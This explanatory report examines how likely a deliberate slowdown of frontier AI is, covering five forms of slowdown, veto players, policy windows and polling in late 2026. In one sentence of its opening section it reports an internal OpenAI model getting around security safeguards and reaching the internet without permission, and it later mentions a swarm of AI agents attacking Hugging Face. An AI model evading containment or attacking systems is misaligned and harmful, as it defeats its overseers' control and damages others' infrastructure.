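# How likely is a deliberate slowdown of frontier AI, and what could bring one about?

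## What counts as a deliberate slowdown, and who could bring one about?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. A deliberate slowdown is a choice to reduce the pace of that work, rather than a reduction caused by technical limits or a lack of money. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, called for slower progress.

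How likely a deliberate slowdown is depends on what counts as one. By the loosest definition, it has already happened. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The strictest definition would require the United States and China to both stop frontier training and check that the other had stopped, which the two governments have not agreed to do. Two people who agree on every fact may therefore put the probability at 99% and 2% because they define a slowdown differently.

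### Five forms of slowdown

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, huge numbers of chips process vast amounts of text and other data so that the model learns to predict it. Further training shapes the model's behavior, testers look for dangers, and the company may use the model in its own research before selling access. A slowdown can happen at any of these stages, and delaying one does not necessarily delay the others.

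Five forms, from weakest to strongest, cover most of what people propose:

1. Company pacing. The leading developers agree to hold back, and outsiders see several of them postpone training runs or releases on the same published terms.
2. Release approval. A government body must clear each model before the public can use it, and finished models sit unreleased for weeks or months while their developers wait.
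3. A binding limit. The law puts a ceiling on how fast capability may grow or how much computing power a training run may use, and a developer that could go further stops at the ceiling.
4. A national halt. Every frontier training run in one country, in practice the United States, stops by a given date and does not restart for months or longer.
5. A verified US–China halt. Both governments order their developers to stop, and inspectors or monitoring equipment confirm on each side that the large training runs have ended.

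The two halts are pauses, meaning slowdowns in which some class of frontier training stops for a time. The ranking is rough, because a long queue for release approval could delay developers more than a high limit on computing power would.

Pacing is the executives' word for slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described it as making sure that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, and added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The first step in the essay's plan, which one company can take alone, is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. This access matters for the definition because a company short of chips or cash can present a delay as caution, and an evaluator with an employee's access has some chance of telling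 whether the delay was deliberate.

A delay by a single company does not count as company pacing, because rivals can use the time to catch up. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared a lull in August 2026 to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow. On September 29, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia accepted a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but Basu summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, and an agreement on those terms is not a slowdown.

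For release approval, Amodei has proposed rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft, with technical testing for frontier models. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national testing law that could block unsafe models, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. In August, the White House also had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release.

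This kind of approval comes late in the process, though. Unless the rules also cover internal use, a developer waiting for clearance can use the finished model to help build its successor. The public would see fewer releases while research inside the companies continued at full speed. Anthropic is testing a rule to address this gap. Lotz reported that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve future models. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human involvement.

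A binding limit needs a numerical threshold, and choosing what to measure is hard. Regulators could cap training compute, the total amount of calculation used in a training run. They can estimate it in advance from the number of chips and how long they will operate. But training methods improve, so the same compute yields a more capable model each year. Capping capability avoids that problem, but a developer learns how capable a model is only once training is under way.

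OpenAI prefers to measure capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, makes the case for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains) becomes relative to people. The company suggests perplexity as the shared yardstick. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each successive word in a text of *N* words, its perplexity is

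exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower scores are better, so a limit would set a minimum score, and no model could go below it until its developer had shown that the safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal names no first threshold, nobody to check compliance and no penalty. It would need all three to be a binding limit.

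Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont is probably the most prominent American officeholder who supports a national halt. He wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of pacing, opposes a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible.

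Amodei's ideas for dealing with China therefore stop short of a halt. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists them in order of difficulty. The most feasible is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei likened that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. A verified halt would require more than any of these, because a country that cheated would gain on a rival that had stopped.

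### Who has to agree

A veto player is an actor who can block a policy change by withholding consent. The political scientist George Tsebelis, who developed the idea, argued that change is harder when there are more veto players and their aims are further apart. The five forms of slowdown face different sets of veto players.

| Form | Who must consent | Who could undo it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
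| Company pacing | The boards and chief executives of all the leading developers | Any one developer, by leaving; courts, under antitrust law |
| Release approval | Congress and the president, or the president alone where existing law allows | Courts; a later president or Congress |
| Binding limit | Congress and the president | Courts; a later Congress and president |
| National halt | Congress and the president, or perhaps the president alone under emergency powers | Courts; a later president or Congress |
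| Verified US–China halt | Both governments, and two-thirds of the US Senate if it takes the form of a treaty | Either government, by withdrawing or cheating |

An ordinary US law needs a majority in the House of Representatives, in practice 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Courts do not approve laws in advance, but a judge can suspend a rule within days of a lawsuit. Company boards have no formal say over a statute, though they can lobby against it and sue once it passes.

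Stronger forms of slowdown do not always need more people to agree. Company pacing looks like the mildest of the five forms, yet one serious rival can defeat it by refusing to take part. It may also conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to limit output. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. ABC News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company need not wait for an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. A president with the right legal authority could impose a much stronger slowdown without anyone else's agreement, at least until a court intervened. The government order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 showed how quickly official action can reach a model already in use.

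Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but observed that Anthropic was winning that race, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Company pacing lets the firms that profit from speed decide how fast to go. The other four forms give that decision to governments, which is much of their appeal to critics like Karpf and also why they need so many votes.

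### How consent can change

Veto players change their minds, sometimes quickly, and political scientists have several terms for the conditions under which they do.

Salience is how much an issue affects which candidates people vote for, as distinct from what they tell pollsters about it. A voter may favor strict rules for AI and still vote based on the price of groceries. Sanders was making a claim about salience when he told CNN, in remarks Newsweek quoted, that AI had become "a major campaign issue" in the November midterm elections.

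A focusing event is a sudden harm, both visible and serious, that moves an issue up the political agenda. Amodei worried that people would dismiss an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it injured nobody and did little economic damage. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

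A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that large changes can pass. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on interviews with people who made policy in Washington. Kingdon described three streams that mostly run separately:

- Problem: people come to see some condition as one that government should fix.
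- Proposal: specialists work out remedies, often years before anyone in power wants them.
- Politics: elections, the public mood and organized interests determine what officeholders are willing to take up.

A window opens when the streams meet, usually because a persistent advocate links a proposal to a problem that already has attention. It closes when attention drifts, the people in office change, or officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

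On this account, an AI accident does not produce a slowdown by itself. Lawmakers in a hurry use text that is already drafted, and if the only finished text is a reporting requirement, they may pass that and move on. The five forms therefore compete for the same chance to legislate, and a weak measure can use it up. The White House accord may prove to be an example. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished, Basu wrote, while Amodei, who also signed, called it only "a start".

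### Feasibility and probability

Two different questions hide in "could it happen?". Feasibility concerns whether a slowdown could pass if people with influence seriously tried. Probability concerns whether it will happen, which depends as well on whether anyone tries. Since nobody halts an industry by accident, the two are related roughly like this:

P(slowdown) = P(serious attempt) × P(success, given a serious attempt)

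The last term, feasibility, is the chance that a serious attempt at a slowdown would succeed. With invented numbers, if an attempt is 80% likely and has a 10% chance of success, the probability of a slowdown is 8%. The probability is also 8% if an attempt is only 10% likely but has an 80% chance of success. The obstacle in the first case is a veto player, and in the second it is that hardly anyone is pushing for a slowdown.

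The terms also affect each other. Few people spend years on a cause they consider hopeless, so a general belief that a halt is infeasible makes an attempt less likely, even if the belief is wrong. A failed attempt can also raise the odds for the next one by leaving behind a draft law and a coalition.

Any probability estimate also needs a deadline, a country and a minimum length for the slowdown. A slowdown could mean Anthropic's 14-day wait or the "extra year or two", 26 to 52 times as long, that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

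### The position in early December 2026

Some companies in the United States have delayed frontier AI, but no federal law limits its pace. The outgoing Republican-led Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to pass restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Democrats take control in January 2027, and several AI bills are already waiting in committee. Any of them would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for shared limits,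 but neither has persuaded the other developers to accept any. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded, but the hotline would not stop training in either country.

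## Does the public want AI development slowed?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and hardly any think it is moving too slowly. Majorities also back a pause, or oppose building superintelligence, when pollsters offer those ideas on their own. Fewer people choose a halt when they are also offered a milder remedy. *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 66% of likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards, while only 21% preferred a ban on more powerful systems. Much of the support for a halt therefore seems to reflect a desire for some kind of action rather than for a halt in particular.

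### From "too fast" to "ban"

The least demanding question to ask the public is whether AI is developing too fast, since a person can say yes without wanting anyone to act. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, the same month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27% said the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

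Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) had found almost the same thing in February, with 63% of 5,119 adults answering "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". The two polls show no sign that the executives' warnings changed many minds. But the polls are not quite comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure and almost none of AP-NORC's did. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% of Pew's sample thought AI was developing too fast, against 65% of AP-NORC's.

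The same problem explains an apparent dip in the spring. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in its May 9–11 poll for The Economist, and YouGov found 65% three weeks later. The answers in the first poll add up to 100% but those in the second add up to only 88%, so the later poll probably let people say they didn't know. Excluding the missing 12%, the later figure is 74%. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that only half of voters in a new poll thought AI was moving too fast.

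Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. These answers don't show whether respondents want development slowed, since someone can be surprised by the pace and still welcome it.

Public support is highest for developing AI carefully. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, about 8 in 10 chose careful development to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later (Axios, *Americans to business*). The other option was to go fast and accept mistakes along the way, which few people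 would choose for any product.

Pollsters get somewhat lower numbers when they ask specifically about slowing down. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cited an Ipsos poll from March in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. In the same poll, 76% agreed that people need to keep up with AI. Respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, so both figures may be a little high. Asking about the opposite statement as well is one way to correct for this. The academic survey *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people separately whether they supported and whether they opposed regulation that slows AI, then reversed the second score and averaged the two.

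CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. That is close to what the executives call pacing, but not to a national halt.

The best evidence on a pause is from 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group that studies China, reports two surveys. YouGov found 58–61% of Americans in favor of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research institute, found 51% in favor and 25% against. The newest figure is higher, at 68%, and comes from a poll about a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, reported in September in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). But the bill combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, and a voter who likes only one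 of them may still support it.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a poll about superintelligence that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted among 1,000 registered voters in late September. The firm defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It found that 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Opposing what a company does is a weaker position than wanting a law against it. But in an earlier poll, reported in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know.

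| Position | Poll | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, for AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | 64% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | 63% |
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, for The Economist, May 2026 | US adults | 71% |
| Develop AI carefully, not rapidly | Balara, for Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | About 80% |
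| AI development needs to slow down | Public Citizen, citing Ipsos, March 2026 | Americans | 66% |
| Pause some AI development for six months | Jamestown Foundation, citing YouGov, 2023 | Americans | 58–61% |
| Companies should not build superintelligence | Mousicos, on Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 58% |

Support for the strongest measures is perhaps 10 or 20 points lower than support for general caution, a smaller gap than one might expect. However, none of the questions in the table offered a middle option.

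### When slowing has a price

Opponents of a slowdown most often argue that it could let China become the world leader in AI. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people about AI policy before and after they considered that threat. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, from about 19% to 33%. That is a large shift for one argument, but two-thirds of respondents still did not choose the fastest option.

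Other pollsters, including Fox News in the poll above, mentioned China in the question and still found majorities for caution. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* reports an April 2026 survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. People care about the lead, but they care more about keeping AI under human control. When Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June, only 22% called American leadership in AI not too important or not at all important. According to Fortune, about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China.

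Support for a slowdown would probably fall further if people thought it would delay medical treatments than it does when pollsters mention China. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked what effect AI would have on 13 areas of life over ten years. Medical research was the only one where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. In the other 12, from the economy to children's safety online, more people expected harm. The Axios Harris question mentioned delayed breakthroughs, but an abstract breakthrough is easier to give up than a cancer drug, and a campaign against a pause would surely talk about the drug.

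Concern about jobs mostly pushes public opinion toward slowing AI, because Americans tend to see job losses as a consequence of fast development. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many adults wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

### How much the wording matters

In April 2023, YouGov tested whether the wording of a poll question changed support for a six-month AI pause. It split respondents into three groups. Support was 58% among those who saw only the question, 61% among those who also read the case for a pause, and 60% among those who read the cases for and against. The short counterargument made almost no difference, but few people had heard the debate at the time and no party had taken a side.

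Rethink Priorities got a lower figure, 51%, when it told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of the more than 1,000 in the original wording. This suggests the effect may be larger, but the institute also used a different sample, so the gap of 7 to 10 points may have other causes.

Broader framing does change people's views. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed some participants a text that presented AI as social progress and others one that presented it as a Pandora's box. The first group was more supportive of AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures of virtual assistants, robots or menacing film AIs made no difference by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text.

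Poll results on human extinction vary far more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites two polls from 2023, one in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity and another in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that it would cause human extinction. A September 2026 Common Dreams article is titled *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. When YouGov asked in the late spring whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Many people evidently think a catastrophe is possible but do not expect one. That view is enough to justify caution, but it makes public support for a permanent ban harder to win.

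### Polls by campaign groups

Groups that want stricter AI policy have asked the public the most detailed questions about it, and they choose the wording. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the organization behind the pause letter, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Requiring proof of safety makes the pause more attractive, because opposing it sounds like accepting unsafe AI. It could also make the pause endless, because there is no agreed standard of proof.

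The AI Policy Institute used forced choices, which are harder to dismiss. It presented the case against regulation alongside the case for it, then made 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies:

- mandatory standards or no regulation: 78% to 8%
- mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems: 66% to 21%
- a temporary ban or no regulation: 63% to 17%

Taken together, the AI Policy Institute results show that voters prefer standards to a ban, and a ban to no rules. A ban is therefore few voters' first choice, but many would accept one if the only alternative were to do nothing. Headlines such as "68% support a pause" come from questions that don't offer standards as an option. The institute likewise found that support for a ban on local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose standards instead.

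The institute's sympathies could have inflated the totals for regulation, but they give it little reason to understate support for a ban. Its results also fit the CBS finding that people want to slow AI but not stop it.

### The trend since 2023

No pollster has asked the same question about the pace of AI every year since 2023, so the trend has to come from more general measures. Pew Research Center has the longest series. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three years since, while AI became much more capable and about half of adults began using chatbots.

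Other repeated polls showed larger shifts. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share saying AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that negative views of AI in YouGov's polling rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

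Public opinion of AI has clearly worsened since 2025. It is worse than in 2023 on some survey questions but not on others, and Gallup's figures suggest that some of the recent decline only reversed an earlier improvement.

### Party, age and use

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to favor slowing AI, but the size of the gap varies widely between polls. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI development was moving "too fast". In YouGov's late spring poll, the figures were 71% and 66%, with independents lowest at 59%. President Trump had spoken out against a slowdown by the time of the AP-NORC poll, which may have pulled some Republicans toward his position, but differences between the two pollsters could also explain the wider gap.

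The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in June and July that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the center's release, the political scientist Matt Levendusky called the relative lack of partisan polarization on AI "particularly striking". Such agreement is unusual in American politics and would help anyone trying to pass a law, but it could disappear if one party made slowing AI its cause.

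The evidence on age is contradictory. In YouGov's May poll, 79% of people over 65 said AI was advancing too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. Fox News found the reverse, with voters under 30 more inclined to caution and those over 65 more willing to forge ahead. In the Axios Harris poll, baby boomers were the most cautious at 91% and millennials the least at 63%, while Gen Z, younger still, was at 74%. It seems clearer that young adults have become more pessimistic about AI in general. Gallup found that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 said it does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

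People who use AI a lot like it more. In the summer Annenberg survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Some of this gap must be because people who dislike AI avoid it. But 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, only 8 points fewer than non-users, so wider use may not reduce the demand for rules much.

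### Outside the United States

There is much less evidence on whether people outside the United States support a pause. The Jamestown Foundation asked students at elite Chinese universities a version of the 2023 pause question and found less support than either American survey had. These students are likely to include some of China's future engineers and officials, but they don't represent the Chinese public. The American majorities also can't be taken as evidence of opinion in Britain or the European Union, where voters would be trusting different governments and have fewer frontier developers to lose.

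### From opinion to a binding policy

Polls show that few Americans want AI to go faster. In every 2026 poll that reported the answer "too slow", between 1% and 8% of respondents chose it. An officeholder who proposed slowing AI would therefore not be going against public opinion.

The polls are weaker evidence of what the public would accept as law. Most of the questions refer to "AI", which for many people means chatbots, fake videos and software at work. A respondent who thinks all that is moving too fast may not have a view on whether Anthropic should start its next training run. People's opinions, though real, also shift. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers on AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers.

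The public also disagrees on who should be in charge. Fox News found voters split among the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). Any slowdown would put either the government or companies in control, but in the Pew Research Center survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly.

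Of the five forms, release approval has the clearest support. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. A verified halt with China starts from a worse position, since 74% of Americans surveyed by the America's New Majority Project did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. None of these percentages measures how much voters care about the issue, so a senator cannot tell from them how many votes ignoring the public would lose.

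## Why has majority support not produced a slowdown?

Majority support has not produced a slowdown mainly because few Americans vote based on candidates' positions on AI, so politicians risk few votes by ignoring the majority. American legislatures also often fail to enact what majorities want, even on issues that get more attention. In addition, the current president opposes slowing down.

### How few voters put AI first

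Every month or so, Gallup asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table for 2026 has no separate category for AI. In August and September, 1% of respondents named the nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology. The true share may be a little higher, since a person who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment".

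Other polls before the November midterms had similar results. In a New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. AI tied for 19th place, while the economy came first with 22%. The share naming AI was higher in battleground states but still under 1%.

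In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem. When Ipsos (2026) asked the question in February, AI was not among the listed answers, so anyone who wanted to choose it had to pick "other", which 7% of all respondents did. The 3% therefore does not show a sharp rise since February.

Far more people call AI important when they don't have to rank it against other issues. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on Election Day in which 42% of registered voters said limiting the construction of data centers was very important or the most important issue to them. In the same poll, 48% said the cost of living was the top issue (Lange, 2026, *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*). *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) reports that 81% said it was essential or important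 for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

| What voters had to do | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name the issue that matters most to their vote | Hashim and colleagues, on New York Times/Siena | AI or data centers: under 0.5% |
| Name the country's most important problem | Gallup | Computers and technology: 1% |
| Choose the most important problem from a list | Hashim and colleagues, on Reuters/Ipsos | AI: 3% |
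| Rate the importance of limiting data centers | Stokel-Walker, on Reuters/Ipsos | Very or most important: 42% |
| Say whether candidates need a plan for AI and jobs | Harbath | Essential or important: 81% |

The low figures are the better guide to how people vote, because a voter with one ballot has to trade issues off against each other. But people rarely name an issue that the parties aren't fighting over, even one they might care about a good deal if a candidate raised it.

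Political scientists use choice experiments to test how much an issue affects how people vote. They show participants pairs of imaginary candidates whose positions vary at random, ask which one they prefer, and work out how much each position changes the result. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan used this kind of experiment to study 34 issues in Britain in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* (2020). They found that voters attached considerable importance to some issues that politicians had stopped debating, such as the death penalty. The same could be true of AI. To find out, an experiment would have to pit a candidate who wants a slowdown against one who doesn't, while also varying their party and their positions on taxes and abortion. Asking whether candidates should have a plan for AI is a much weaker test, since a voter can say yes without giving up anything.

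### Majorities often do not get their way

Policies with majority support become law less often than most people would guess. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, estimated public support for 39 policies in each US state and found that state law matched the majority's view only about half the time.

Lax and Phillips distinguished between responsiveness and congruence. Policy is responsive if states where more people support a measure are more likely to have it, and the states did well by that standard. Policy is congruent if it matches what the majority wants. It can be responsive but not congruent if, say, legislators won't act on a measure until 65% of people support it. In an earlier study of gay rights laws, Lax and Phillips found that even clear supermajorities were sometimes not enough.

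In one study, public opinion had more influence on the gay rights policies that received more attention. In the other, which covered 39 policies, state law was more likely to match the majority's view on issues that received more attention. When an issue gets little attention, legislators seem to rely more on their party, their own ideology and lobbyists.

The federal record is, if anything, worse. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). When a narrow majority of Americans wanted a change, they got it about 30% of the time, and when 80% wanted it, about 43% of the time. Support for slowing AI mostly falls between a narrow majority and 80%. Many of the changes in the study were much smaller than halting an industry's main line of research, so these rates shouldn't be read as the odds of an AI slowdown. But they show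 that a large majority can easily fail to change federal policy, even in ordinary circumstances.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an explanation of who wins instead. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Voters cared little about these rules, and managers usually got the ones they wanted. Culpepper argues that this was mainly because managers knew more than anyone else. Legislators deferred to their expertise, journalists relied on them for explanations, and working groups where business was well represented made many of the real decisions. But once executive pay became a public scandal, politicians had a reason to act against business, and expertise gave managers less influence.

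Culpepper's theory partly fits frontier AI. A rule about training compute or perplexity is at least as technical as a takeover code, and the companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. The White House accord, which relies on self-policing, is roughly what the theory would predict. But the theory also assumes that business knows what it wants, and the heads of two leading developers have asked for a slowdown.

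### The 2013 vote on background checks

The best-known American example of a popular measure failing is the Senate vote on gun background checks in April 2013. Four months earlier, a gunman had murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending background checks to sales at gun shows and over the internet. In polls, around 90% of Americans supported checks on all gun buyers. The amendment received 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed.

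The Senate's rules explain part of this, since a simple majority of senators did vote for the amendment. Much of the rest is explained by how little the issue mattered to most voters. Just before the vote, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans named guns as the country's most important problem, even after Sandy Hook. The people who did care mostly opposed the amendment. Pew Research Center found in 2013 that 23% of people who prioritized gun rights had given money to a group active on gun policy, compared with 5% of people who prioritized gun control.

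A senator could lose votes by supporting a measure that most voters favor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of voters support the measure but only 1% of those supporters would change their vote over it. Supporting it gains the senator 0.9% of the electorate. If the other 10% oppose it and 15% of them would change their vote, supporting it loses 1.5%, for a net loss of 0.6 percentage points.

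Support for the bill was also weaker than support for background checks in general. After the amendment failed, Pew Research Center and The Washington Post found that 47% of Americans were angry or disappointed and 39% were happy or relieved. By then, the question was about a particular bill that President Obama wanted. Toomey later said that some Republicans had not wanted to be seen helping the president. A bill to slow AI could lose support in the same way once it had a sponsor, a party and known opponents.

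Gun control faces opposition from gun owners who vote on that issue alone. An AI slowdown has no obvious equivalent, because hardly any voters think AI is moving too slowly. A senator who backed a slowdown would face opposition from companies, donors and the White House, but probably not from many constituents. The senator would also gain few votes by backing it.

### What the midterms showed

AI mattered more in the 2026 midterms than in any earlier American election, but the issue was mostly data centers. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counted 41 ballot measures on data centers nationwide, and voters sided against data centers in all but one. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Voters in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating restrictions on large developers seeking tax breaks.

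These results are stronger evidence than a poll because people were deciding what would happen in their own towns. They are weaker evidence of national opinion, though, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. People may also vote against a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, without having an opinion on whether to slow frontier AI.

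Campaigns clearly thought the subject would win votes. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis from the news site Semafor, quoted by Merchant. Hashim and colleagues reported that technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. In almost half of the key battleground races, the party's House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in the messages it posts online for allied groups to copy. The committee's main attack was that Republicans had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers.

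Republicans used the issue too. A Trump-backed super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections) attacked Democrats over their links to data centers, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised a lawsuit against OpenAI. Most of these messages were about money, corruption or harm to consumers. One advertisement in Montana came much closer to the case for a slowdown. In it, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

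It is hard to find a race for office that AI decided. A few days before the election, Hashim and colleagues predicted that no candidate could credibly attribute a win or loss to AI. They thought AI fed into broader worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills. Exit polls are not much help with a new issue, because voters usually pick from a short list. The main national exit poll in 2024 offered five issues, and AI was not one of them.

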